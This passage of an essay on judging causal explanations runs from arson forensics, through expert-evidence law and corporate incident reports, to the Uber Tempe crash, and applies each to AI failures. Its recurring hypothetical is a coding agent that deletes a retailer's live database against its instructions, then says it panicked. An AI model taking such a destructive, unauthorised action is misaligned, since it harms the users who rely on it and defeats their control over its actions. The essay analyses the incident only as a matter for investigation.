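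The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Final Report on Complaint No. 09.01* (2011) compares his evidence with the later views of two fire scientists, Craig Beyler and John DeHaan. Much of the difference concerns flashover, the moment when hot gases under the ceiling radiate enough heat to ignite nearly everything exposed in the room.

| Sign | What Vasquez took it to mean | What fire scientists now think |
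|---|---|---|
| V-shaped burn on a wall | The fire may have started at the foot of the V | Something burned there at some stage, not necessarily first |
| Puddle-shaped burns on the floor | Someone poured a liquid | Flashover, melting carpet and falling debris can leave similar shapes |
| Deep charring near the floor | The fire started there | Heat from a fully burning room can char a floor deeply, while burning liquid alone does not last long enough |
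| Several separate burned areas | Someone lit several fires | Radiated heat and falling debris often cause them |
| Brown stains on concrete | An accelerant burned there | Sustained heat from other sources is a more common cause |
| Melted aluminium | Only an accelerant burns that hot | Ordinary and liquid fuels burn at similar temperatures |
| Finely cracked window glass | The fire burned fast and hot | Water from the fire hoses cracked the hot glass |

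None of this rules out arson, since a poured liquid can also leave puddle-shaped burns. But if accidental fires that pass flashover leave such burns just as often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the burns are no evidence either way. Seven signs add little if flashover can produce most of them together. The prosecution also had one sample, from under the front door's threshold, that tested positive for an accelerant. That is better evidence than a burn pattern, but it doesn't establish that anyone poured liquid through the house.

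Vasquez testified that he had investigated 1,200 to 1,500 fires and that nearly all were arson. The 2006 *Report on the Peer Review of the Expert Testimony*, by Carpenter, Churchward and colleagues, pointed out that his office had classified only about half of its fires as arson between 1980 and 2005. Even that share is high because local departments tended to call the office when they already suspected arson. His experience could not have corrected him, because he could seldom learn the true cause of a fire he had misjudged.

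Carpenter and colleagues were five experts working unpaid for the Innocence Project, which campaigns for people it believes were wrongly convicted. They concluded that every sign of arson used at the trial was invalid, and said that a federal handbook had explained the effects of flashover as early as 1980. They also stated flatly that the fire was not arson. Their argument about burn patterns doesn't support that, because the patterns can't show whether the fire was arson or an accident. The Death Penalty Information Center's *INNOCENCE* reports that other experts said the proper finding was "undetermined".

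Another Texan, Ernest Willis, had been on death row since 1987 on similar evidence. After a federal court granted him relief on other grounds, the district attorney commissioned a review of the fire science and dropped the case. Willis left prison eight months after Willingham's execution.

In August 2010, the state fire marshal's office still stood by the original Willingham investigation, a position the Commission called "untenable". One of the Commission's 17 recommendations was that agencies tell the people involved in a case when new science would materially change its result. But the Commission made no finding of negligence. The state's attorney general had advised that it could not evaluate evidence tested or used in court before September 2005, or work by bodies that were not accredited at the time. The fire marshal's office agreed to review old convictions, and PBS's *Texas Arson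 Review Yields a Handful of Questionable Cases* reports that a review identified 26 in which flawed science may have led to the finding of arson.

### Burning the house next door but one

A year before the Corsicana fire, two women and four children died in a fire on Lime Street in Jacksonville, Florida. One woman's husband became the main suspect. Prosecutors hired the fire investigator John Lentini, who chaired the 2006 Willingham review. He calculated that the house would have taken about 20 minutes to reach flashover, according to WNIJ (2011), and he initially thought the evidence pointed to arson.

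The city owned a condemned house of the same design two doors away. Lentini's team fitted its living room with the same kind of carpet, similar curtains and new wallpaper, then set fire to the couch without any accelerant and filmed it. The room reached flashover in less than five minutes. Lentini says in *Bad Science Goes Up in Smoke* that he and his colleagues had all believed what they'd been taught, and that Lime Street proved them wrong.

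The investigators also set a second test fire, with a liquid accelerant. The two fires did not establish which account of the original fire was true, and the prosecutor decided not to go to trial. In the terms used for AI failures, the first test fire settled a point of general causation, that a burning couch could do this without an accelerant, but not the specific causation of the original fire.

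One test was enough to refute the investigators' belief that an accidental fire could not spread so quickly, because a single counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If they had claimed only that fast fires are usually arson, checking the claim would have required many test fires, simulating both accidents and arson. The result is also easier to trust because it went against the side that had hired the experts, just as a vendor's admission of fault is easier to trust than its denial.

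### Fifty-three investigators and two burned rooms

Lime Street exposed a mistake about one kind of fire, but it did not measure how often investigators were wrong. *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* (Carman, 2013) describes a small test that did. In 2005, instructors from the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) built two nearly identical furnished rooms, lit a fire in a different place in each, and let both burn for a few minutes past flashover. Then 53 fire investigators attending a training seminar walked through and named the quarter of each room where they thought the fire had begun.

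Three of the 53 investigators were right about the first room, and a different three were right about the second. If all 53 had picked a quarter of the room at random, about 13 would have been right on average, and three or fewer would have been right only about once in 4,000 tries. The investigators did so much worse than chance because the burn patterns misled them in much the same way.

According to Carman, a fire uses up most of the oxygen in a room after flashover, and then burns hardest wherever fresh air reaches it. In both rooms the wall opposite the open door was badly burned, although neither fire had started there. Many investigators had learned to look for the lowest and deepest burning, which can lead them to the place with the best air supply.

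Better training would have helped only where evidence of the fire's origin survived. In the first room, a mark near the origin remained, but in the second, even the ATF staff who knew where they had lit the fire could find no trace of its start.

The test was also harder than real work because the investigators had only a brief look, could not move debris and had no witnesses to interview. Instructors on a federal course recalled that fewer than 10% of each class passed a similar exercise, but nobody kept written records. In *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, Gorbett and Tinsley cited Carman's exercise and complained of a lack of studies that measure investigators' performance.

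### The guide and its rule against guessing by elimination

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes safety standards, published a guide to fire investigation called NFPA 921 in 1992. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' summary of the method in the 2021 edition, investigators collect evidence, form hypotheses about where the fire began, and test each one against the evidence and the science of fire. They then look for the cause in the same way.

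Many investigators resisted the guide. In the 1990s, their main professional association told a court that fire investigation was "less scientific" than the fields to which judges applied strict tests. It did not endorse the guide until 2000 (Lentini, 2012, *The Evolution of Fire Investigation and Its Impact on Arson Cases*). During one early revision, about 150 people asked the guide's committee to take the science out. According to NFPA Journal (2022), their submissions had the same wording and grammatical mistakes.

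In 2011 the guide rejected a practice called negative corpus. The investigator rules out the wiring, the heater and every other known source of ignition, then concludes that someone must have used a lighter and taken it away, with no evidence of one. Cozen O'Connor's *Establishing the Cause of a Fire Through the Process of Elimination* (2013) quotes the guide's objection that this "generates un-testable hypotheses".

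Investigators who follow this practice also treat a failure to find an accidental cause as proof that there was none. Suppose that of every 100 fires, 50 are accidents and 50 are arson, and that investigators can identify the cause of 35 of the accidents. If arsonists never leave a trace, 65 fires will have no known cause. An investigator who called all 65 arson would be wrong about 15 of them, or 23%. The error rate would be higher in badly burned buildings, where an accidental cause is harder to find.

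Elimination is still legitimate when there is evidence for the explanation that remains. The podcast Fire Investigation INFOCUS discusses a case in which the defence tried to dismiss a finding of arson in a commercial building as negative corpus. The investigator had found no source of ignition in the debris, but several small fires had burned at knee height. He supported his finding with a timeline and experimental burns, and the jury convicted.

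Nobody knows how many false findings of arson the guide has prevented. Lentini reports that the share of American fires classed as arson fell from about 15% in 1999 to about 6% in 2008. In Massachusetts it fell from more than 20% to less than 2% between 1984 and 2008. A journalist who studied a similar fall in Texas attributed it to investigators making fewer mistakes, while the Massachusetts fire marshal credited public education and successful prosecutions. Official forms had also dropped the category "suspicious", which had been counted with arson. The journalist's and the marshal's explanations are also causal claims made after the fact, and the marshal had an interest in people accepting his.

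Citing the guide does not guarantee good work either. *Scientific Method Use Application and Gap Analysis* (Gorbett, 2023) argues that investigators need specific procedures for forming and testing hypotheses, because a list of steps leaves most of the reasoning to them.

### Measuring how often a method is right

The guide describes how investigators should reason, but not how often those who follow it are right. Error rates became the main issue in the wider debate about forensic science. In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It found that experts were presenting many kinds of evidence in criminal trials, including bite marks and marks on bullets, without meaningful validation or known error rates.

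In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers who advised President Obama, turned this criticism into a standard with two parts. A method has foundational validity if repeated tests with known answers have shown that it gives consistent and accurate results, with a measured error rate low enough for the intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the particular case was able to use it reliably, did so, and claimed no more certainty than the tests support.

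Some methods depend on a person's judgement, which nobody can check step by step. To measure how often such methods fail, PCAST wants many examiners to test many samples whose origin the testers know. If a method wrongly declares a match once in every 50 tests of samples that don't match, a reported match has a likelihood ratio of at most 50, whatever the examiner's experience. PCAST doesn't accept experience, professional consensus or certification as a substitute for such tests.

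An examiner can also misuse a good method after learning too much about the case. PCAST describes a rape case in Georgia in which two experts who knew that one suspect had implicated another said they could not exclude the second man as a source of the mixed DNA. When researchers gave the same DNA evidence to 17 other experts without that background, only one agreed, and 12 excluded him.

Laboratories hoped to remove such judgement with software that calculates how well a suspect's DNA fits a mixture from several people. PCAST considered the software a major improvement but noted that its developers had done most of the studies of it. It wanted tests by groups with no stake in the result. The two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, had given different results for the same fingernail sample in a New York murder case, and the judge excluded the DNA evidence.

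PCAST also limited its approval to the conditions that researchers had tested. It accepted the programs for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. For mixtures of four people, the published studies of TrueAllele had used 7 and 17 samples, and those of STRmix had used only 2 and 3. Medical geneticists validating an important test would typically use hundreds.

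### Objections to PCAST, and reform since

The Justice Department said it would not adopt PCAST's recommendations. Kaminar's article for Texas prosecutors lists further objections, including the FBI's complaint that PCAST's criteria were subjective and ATF's complaint that PCAST had ignored studies of firearms evidence. The DC Department of Forensic Sciences' *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* cites reviewers who accused PCAST of misapplying statistics.

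The most damaging charge was that PCAST had overlooked published studies that met its own criteria. PCAST replied in an addendum that it had searched the literature again and had asked its critics to name such studies. It said the Justice Department had none to add.

The charge of subjectivity is stronger, since there is no formula for how many studies are enough. Classifying a method as simply valid or invalid can also waste information. A method that detects 90% of true matches and wrongly reports a match in 10% of the other cases has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is useful alongside other evidence. But the jury can weigh a reported match correctly only if someone has measured those rates.

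PCAST's criticism led to more data. In 2018, Jo-Anne Bright and colleagues pooled results from 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures of DNA from three to six people. The sample was no longer too small, but the group still included developers of STRmix. In a 2021 draft review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, found that too little of the data on DNA mixtures was public for outsiders to judge how reliable the methods were.

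Texas adopted a national standard for fire investigators' qualifications in 2011, but better training in burn patterns does not protect a defendant from a bad laboratory report. The Intercept (2025) describes the case of Michelle Taylor, whom Florida prosecutors accused of murder by arson. A laboratory had reported gasoline in a dozen samples from her home. Lentini, a longtime critic of that laboratory, told her lawyer that he probably could not help if there was that much gasoline. After examining the data behind the report, he concluded that the laboratory was wrong and Taylor was not guilty.

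Lentini was advising the defence, so adversarial allegiance could have affected his reading of the data, but other chemists can check it. If he is right about the gasoline, the case for arson loses its strongest evidence, though that alone would not show how the fire began.

### What carries over to AI failures

Several of these tests, including the likelihood ratio, work for a single AI failure. Suppose the retailer asks its coding agent why it deleted the database, and the agent writes that it panicked and ignored its instructions. The retailer's question may have produced that confession, much as the firefighters' water produced the cracked glass in Corsicana. A model might write much the same confession whatever had caused the deletion.

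The Lime Street method also works for AI failures, and it costs less with software than with houses. If a vendor says that its agent could never delete a live database unless a user told it to, one deletion without a user's instruction in a faithful copy of the system refutes the claim. Investigators should also test the rival explanations, as the Jacksonville team did with its second fire. Lentini similarly points out that an investigator can start a computer model of a fire from a proposed cause and compare the result with the real damage, but cannot run the model in reverse from the damage to the cause.

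The rule against negative corpus also applies to explanations of AI failures. A vendor breaks it by blaming user error just because it found no fault in its model, and a campaigner breaks it by ruling out a few innocent explanations and concluding that the agent meant to do it. Both need some evidence for the cause they name. Without it, they should say that the cause is undetermined, though companies and campaigners are usually reluctant to do so.

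You can't tell from a single incident how often an investigator or a diagnostic tool is right. If a vendor uses an AI model to read transcripts and name the cause of each failure, someone has to test that model on failures whose causes are already known. The vendor's long experience can't replace that test. A support team that has blamed users for nearly all of 1,000 incidents can't know how often it was right, any more than Vasquez could, unless somebody has checked its answers.

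Such tests are easier to arrange for AI than for fires, because researchers can plant known faults in hundreds of test runs. Many runs are needed because a tool that identifies the right cause in 20 out of 20 could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level, whereas 100 out of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones, since a tool that does well on short runs with one obvious fault may do badly on a long run with several. As with the DNA software, people other than the tool's developers should repeat the tests, which requires access to the tool.

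## The Kumho Tire case and the law on party experts

In an American trial, the judge decides whether an expert's explanation is sound enough for the jury to hear. Lawyers call this admissibility and distinguish it from weight, which is how far the jury believes the evidence after hearing it. In Kumho Tire, the leading case on experts who explain why a product failed, an engineer called a worn tire defective because he saw too few signs that anyone had misused it. He reasoned much like the fire investigators who ruled out every accident they could think of and then concluded that the cause was arson.

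### The tire and the two-out-of-four rule

In July 1993, Patrick Carmichael was driving a minivan when one of its rear tires blew out and the van overturned. One passenger died and others suffered severe injuries. The Carmichaels sued the tire's maker and its distributor. Their case depended largely on Dennis Carlson, a tire failure analyst with a master's degree in mechanical engineering who had worked at Michelin for ten years.

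The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), took it as given that the tread had separated from the tire's inner body and that this had caused the blowout. The parties disagreed about why it had separated. Carlson said the cause is ordinarily a defect unless the tire has suffered "overdeflection", meaning that someone drove on it with too little air or too much load. The tire then overheats, and the bond that holds the tread on can fail. He expected an overdeflected tire to show some of these signs:

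- more tread wear on the shoulders (the outer edges) than in the centre
- a groove where the wire loops at the tire's inner edge had pressed too hard against the wheel
- discoloured or otherwise deteriorating sidewalls
- marks on the rim flange, the lip of the wheel that rests against the tire

If he found fewer than two of the four, and had no reason to suspect a rarer cause, he concluded that the tire was defective.

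The tire was about five years old. Its tread had been 11/32 of an inch deep when new, and Carlson put the remaining depth at between 3/32 of an inch and nothing. It had at least two badly repaired punctures, and he agreed that it should have been off the road. He also found all four of his signs of overdeflection to a limited degree, but he judged each too slight to count. For instance, the extra shoulder wear was mainly on one side, and he thought overdeflection would wear both sides equally.

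Carlson reached his first conclusions from photographs. He first inspected the tire on the morning of his first deposition (sworn questioning by the other side's lawyers before trial), and only for a few hours. He had already signed a report that ruled out overloading and underinflation. His only reason in that report was that the marks from the rim flange looked normal, and he did not rely on a two-out-of-four rule.

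A rule of this kind could still be useful. Suppose 95% of defective tires show fewer than two signs, and 30% of overdeflected tires do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 3.2, which would raise a 50% probability of a defect to 76%. But 50% may be too high a starting probability for a bald tire with two bad repairs. If the probability was 20% before anyone looked for the signs, the same finding raises it only to 44%. Nobody had measured how often overdeflected tires show fewer than two signs. Even if somebody had, the result might not have applied to Carlson's conclusions, because he decided case by case which signs were too slight to count.

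### Why the Court upheld the exclusion

The trial judge excluded Carlson's testimony and gave judgment for Kumho without a trial. The court of appeals reversed, holding that judges had to check the reliability of scientific testimony but not of opinions based on skill and experience. All nine justices of the Supreme Court rejected that distinction. A judge may ask how often an engineer's method has given wrong answers, and may also put some questions to an expert who relies on experience, such as a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours by smell.

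The Court accepted that experts can often detect misuse by looking at a tire and feeling it. The issue was whether Carlson could tell that way why this tire had come apart, and his own answers gave reason to doubt it. He claimed he could interpret small differences in tread wear, yet he could not tell from the wear whether the tire had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. When lawyers asked how he distinguished an overdeflected tire from one that merely looked overdeflected, he repeatedly said that his analysis was subjective. He also said that he would ideally look at many similar tires to interpret a suspicious groove, but he had not done so. The other side's expert had measured more wear on both shoulders than in the centre, which weakened Carlson's reason for dismissing the shoulder wear.

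Although companies often test tires, nobody showed that other tire experts used the two-out-of-four rule, and nobody cited published work supporting it. The Supreme Court added that nobody had argued that Carlson, if he still worked for Michelin, would have called a similar tire defective on the same grounds in a report to his employer. Similarly, if an AI vendor's engineers would not accept "user error" in an internal report, where a wrong diagnosis lets the fault come back, customers have little reason to accept it in a press release.

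The Court held only that the trial judge had discretion to exclude Carlson's testimony. It did not establish that the tire was sound. Justice Stevens agreed about the law but would have sent the case back so that the court of appeals could study the record.

### Daubert, the 1995 question and Joiner

*Kumho Tire* completed a line of cases that began in 1993 with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, in which two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Until then, many courts had asked only whether experts in the field generally accepted a method. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide for themselves whether scientific testimony was reliable. It suggested they consider whether anyone had tested the theory, whether it had been peer reviewed, what its error rate was, and whether the field accepted it.

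The Bendectin case then went back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal court of appeals. In 1995 Judge Alex Kozinski asked whether the experts' opinions came from research they had done independently of the lawsuit or were developed for their testimony. He did not hold their fees against them, since few experts testify for free. He reasoned that researchers who work before a lawsuit exists don't know which answer a client will need. Experts without such research could still rely on peer-reviewed work, or explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to an objective source for their method. He found that the families' experts had done neither adequately. Kozinski also noted that none of the families' statistical experts claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk, the threshold above which the probability of necessity must exceed one half.

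His question is harder to apply to a single AI failure, because nobody can investigate an incident before it happens. It works better for general causation. If a vendor says that a certain kind of instruction makes agents delete data, a paper that described the effect a year before the loss is better support than an experiment the vendor ran the week after it. Kozinski made an exception for fields such as fingerprint analysis, which exist largely to serve the courts. PCAST's later complaints about untested forensic methods seem to weaken the case for that exception.

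In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer who had smoked for years blamed PCBs, chemicals in the equipment he worked on. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after being injected with huge doses, although he was an adult with much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The Supreme Court said there was "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. A judge may exclude a conclusion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. Post-mortems on AI failures often leave a similar gap. A log may prove that the retailer's agent had administrator rights and that the database disappeared, but concluding that the customer caused the loss requires a further step.

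### What Rule 702 now requires

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains the current test. Since December 1, 2023, a qualified expert may give an opinion only if the party offering it "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not that":

- (a) the expert's scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact
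- (b) the testimony is "based on sufficient facts or data"
- (c) the testimony is "the product of reliable principles and methods"
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the facts of the case

The party that calls the expert therefore bears the burden. That was already the law, but according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight. A judge who does that lets the jury hear an opinion based on too little data and leaves the other side to point out the problem.

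An official note from 2000 suggests also asking whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations, and whether the expert was as careful as in ordinary work outside the courtroom. A vendor's expert who blamed the administrator rights without considering the new model version would have trouble with the first question.

### Machine-generated evidence and proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 was written for human witnesses. Suppose the vendor runs the retailer's log through a diagnostic AI model, and the output is that the retailer was at fault. An expert who relies on that output must show that it is reliable. But if a technician who only ran the program reads out the output, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

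The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version it revised in May 2026, AI output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the same four requirements as an expert opinion. The party offering it would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, and would have to give the other side advance notice. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as, in the draft note's example, convincing validation tests with a low error rate. Under the note, judges should also consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output. A transcript-reading model that its own vendor had tested only on short, simple failures would do badly on all of these.

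The rule is not in force and may never be. The first version drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. In June 2026 the committee's parent body sent the draft back for more study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed.

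Some critics feared that Rule 707 would encourage parties to present AI output without a human expert. Law professor Andrea Roth replied that the law already allows this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Another law professor, Jeffrey Bellin, would extend the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives his example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit. Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents this testimony and that his change would.

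Furman doubts that the existing hearsay rule fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies in effect that hearsay law also has exceptions that separate statements worth hearing from the rest. His proposal would cover the statement by the retailer's agent that it had panicked and ignored its instructions. Before a jury heard that statement, somebody would have to justify using it as evidence of why the agent acted. Rule 707 might not cover the statement if a court didn't consider it equivalent to an expert opinion.

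### How courts treat an expert's interest

These tests all concern the quality of an explanation. American courts mostly leave an expert's interest in the outcome to the jury, which decides how much weight to give the testimony. In federal civil cases, experts hired to testify must disclose their pay and the cases they testified in over the previous four years, so the other side can ask about them. This relies on jurors to discount the testimony by the right amount, which the people guessing at coins in a jar failed to do. Judges can appoint neutral experts, but in a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so.

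Canadian courts require expert witnesses to meet a minimum standard of impartiality. In *White Burgess Langille Inman v. Abbott and Haliburton* (2015), shareholders sued their company's former auditors after another accounting firm, Grant Thornton, found problems with the accounts. The shareholders then hired a partner from a different Grant Thornton office as their expert. The auditors objected that she could not be impartial about her own firm's work. The Supreme Court of Canada held that an expert must be willing and able to give fair, objective and non-partisan evidence, and that a judge must exclude the evidence of an expert who is not. The judge should ask whether the expert's opinion would be the same whichever side had hired them.

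The threshold is low, and an expert's sworn statement that they accept the duty is usually enough to meet it unless the other side shows a realistic reason for concern. Working for one of the parties does not by itself disqualify an expert, though a direct financial interest in the result might. Judges can still consider a lesser bias when they decide whether the evidence is useful enough to justify the time it takes and the confusion it may cause. The court let the accountant testify.

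Under England's civil procedure rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to whoever pays them. The best-known account of that duty comes from a 1993 case about the *Ikarian Reefer*, a ship that had run aground and burned. The insurers said the owners had arranged it. Mr Justice Cresswell, who tried the case, thought that misunderstandings about experts' duties had lengthened the trial, so he listed those duties. Experts should not argue a side's case, should mention facts that count against their opinion, and should say when they have too little data for a firm conclusion. He decided for the owners, but in 1995 the Court of Appeal reversed him and found that the grounding and the fire were deliberate.

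Neither approach does much about bias that experts don't notice in themselves. The forensic psychologists who scored offenders differently for the prosecution and the defence could probably all have signed an English declaration or a Canadian oath in good faith. Cresswell's list is still useful because readers can check some of it, such as whether a vendor's report mentions the evidence against its conclusion.

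### A company's own account of an accident

A company's report on its own failure raises a different problem from an expert's opinion. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943) arose after a train struck a car at a crossing in Massachusetts, injuring the driver and killing his wife. Two days later, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railway manager and a state official, but he died before the trial. The railway offered the statement as a business record, which courts admit because businesses depend on keeping accurate records.

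The Supreme Court refused to admit the statement, which one of the appeal judges had described as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". The railway did make such statements regularly, but it used them mainly "in litigating, not in railroading". Payrolls and bills are trustworthy because the company would suffer if they were wrong, whereas an accident statement might serve the railway better if it was wrong in the railway's favour.

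An agent's automatic log is more like the payroll, at least if the vendor uses it to run the service and has not edited it since. The vendor's blog post about the incident is more like the engineer's statement. The vendor generally cannot use its own post to prove that the retailer was at fault, but the retailer can use an admission in the post against the vendor. This is partly for fairness, since a company cannot reasonably object that it had no chance to cross-examine itself, but the result also agrees with the likelihood ratios for denials and admissions.

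This gives companies a reason to avoid writing down what went wrong, or to have lawyers supervise the writing. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a vendor can't make an existing log secret by sending it to a lawyer, though it may be able to withhold the analysis of that log.

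In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from Capital One. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security company, to respond to incidents. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for much the same work, except that Mandiant would now report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, the bank claimed work-product protection.

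In 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over the report, and a district judge agreed. Their test was whether the bank would have commissioned a substantially similar report if it had expected no lawsuit. They concluded that it would have, since it needed to know how the hacker got in whether or not anyone sued. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Target had kept similar material secret in 2015 by running two investigations, one for the business and one for its lawyers.

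Companies can respond to the Capital One ruling by learning less or writing less down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited their contact with the client's staff, and kept the findings from most of the people who could have used them. Some lawyers asked for no written report at all. Interviews cannot establish how common these practices are, or how much better the investigations would have been without them. But an AI vendor that wants its explanation to be protected in court and useful to its engineers faces the same conflict.

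Outsiders can also infer less from a missing report when lawyers routinely advise against writing one. A missing log is more suspicious, because privilege gives a vendor no reason to destroy it. In aviation, by contrast, American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, so the board can publish a probable cause without deciding who pays.

### Do judges apply the tests well?

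Supporters of gatekeeping can point to a study of 399 federal civil rulings from 1980 to 1999 by the research organization RAND, which found that judges excluded a larger share of challenged expert evidence after *Daubert*. The share later fell, perhaps because lawyers had stopped offering the weakest experts or had started challenging stronger ones. RAND could not tell whether the decisions had become more accurate. Testing that would require cases in which researchers already knew whether the expert was right.

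Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff came closer to such a test in 2000. They gave 144 Florida judges descriptions of a study that an expert wanted to present in a sexual harassment case. Some judges read about a sound study, and others about one with a serious flaw, such as a missing control group. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. A year later, Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state judges. Nearly all supported the gatekeeping role, but only about one in twenty clearly understood what an error rate means for a scientific method. Both studies are more than 20 years old, and a judge in a real case also hears from lawyers whose job is to find the flaws.

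Judges have also applied the law unevenly. The legal scholar Michael Risinger reported in 2000 that defendants in civil cases usually won their challenges to plaintiffs' experts, while defendants in criminal cases almost always lost their challenges to the prosecution's. Some of the difference may come from the lawyers, since civil defendants are often companies that can pay for a thorough challenge. But researchers later found problems with forensic evidence, so it is hard to believe that it was so much sounder than the plaintiffs' evidence. In 2005, Edward Cheng and Albert Yoon checked how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court, to see whether they cared which test a state used. A state's adoption of *Daubert* made no measurable difference, which suggests that the wording of the test matters less than the judges and lawyers who apply it.

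Evidence for the 2023 amendment came partly from an interested party, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents companies and the lawyers who defend them. Its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* addresses the AI drafts. LCJ's earlier review of 1,059 rulings from 2020 found that 65% did not mention that the party offering the expert had to show reliability on the balance of probabilities. Corporate defendants gain from stricter rules, but anyone can check the count by reading the same rulings. A judge may also have applied the right standard without stating it, so the 65% is not an error rate.

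### Why a trial rule may not suit public debate

A court has to decide who pays, usually only once, and it can force people to answer questions first. The weaknesses in Carlson's analysis came to light because Kumho's lawyers questioned him under oath and had their own expert measure the tire. A vendor's spokesperson faces no similar scrutiny, so readers who applied Rule 702 to a press release would often lack the information to tell whether it met the standard.

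Exclusion also discards weak but informative evidence. Three independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would together raise a 50% probability to about 96%, although a judge might find each one too weak on its own. Justice Stevens made a related point in *Joiner*, noting that the federal environmental agency also assessed risks by weighing all the studies together. The calculation requires independent findings, however, and the burn patterns in the Willingham house were not independent.

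The right threshold also depends on the decision. Suppose pausing its agent for a week would cost the retailer $10,000, and another deletion in that week would cost $200,000. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that it would prevent a deletion is more than 5%. An explanation too weak to support a damages award can still justify a precaution, and a newspaper or regulator that waited for courtroom proof would warn people too late.

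The person suing has the burden of proof, so when a court excludes their only expert, the defendant normally wins without having to explain anything. In a public dispute, that convention would favour the vendor, which holds the logs and can leave the retailer unable to prove its case by withholding them. But a vendor that announces "user error" is making a causal claim of its own, and it should have to support that claim just as the retailer should have to support its claim that the new model version was at fault.

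## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: early explanations against the final report

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Over the next nine days, the city's police chief, two of the car's suppliers, a maker of driver-assistance technology and a rival developer all commented on what had or hadn't gone wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, took 20 months to complete its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the car's records, so readers can compare the early explanations with a much better-informed one.

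Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo XC90. An employee, called the vehicle operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The first nine days

The police chief, Sylvia Moir, spoke to the San Francisco Chronicle the day after the crash. According to *Police Say Uber Is Likely Not at Fault* (Jenkins, 2018), she thought, based on video from the car, that the collision would have been hard to avoid "in any kind of mode", human or computer, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows into the road. She also repeated the operator's account that it had happened "like a flash". Phoenix New Times later pointed out that her department's investigation had only just begun when she spoke.

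Velodyne made the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Its president, Marta Thoma Hall, told reporters that the lidar could image Herzberg and her bicycle clearly but did not decide when to brake. She added that Velodyne did not know which sensors were on the car that evening, whether they were working, or how Uber's software made decisions. The Los Angeles Times (2018) also reported that John Krafcik, chief executive of the rival developer Waymo, said in a speech that Waymo's software would likely have avoided the death. Waymo had sued Uber over sensor designs and settled in February for $245 million in Uber shares, so it was also a part-owner of Uber.

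Aptiv supplied the radar and camera for the Volvo's standard collision-avoidance system. An Aptiv spokesman said Uber had disabled that system, and that Aptiv did not want people to think its technology had failed. Volvo declined to speculate, according to Insurance Journal's *Supplier Claims Uber Disabled Its Safety Tech in Volvo* (2018).

Mobileye sold chips and sensors to Aptiv, so its products were in the disabled system too. Its chief executive described an experiment in a post, Shashua (2018), *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*. Mobileye played the video that the police had released on a television monitor, ran its own software on the picture, and detected Herzberg about one second before impact. Shashua wrote that the video seemed to show how hard it is to detect and classify objects. He complained that recent advances in AI had attracted "new entrants" who thought they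 could do without the experience of established companies.

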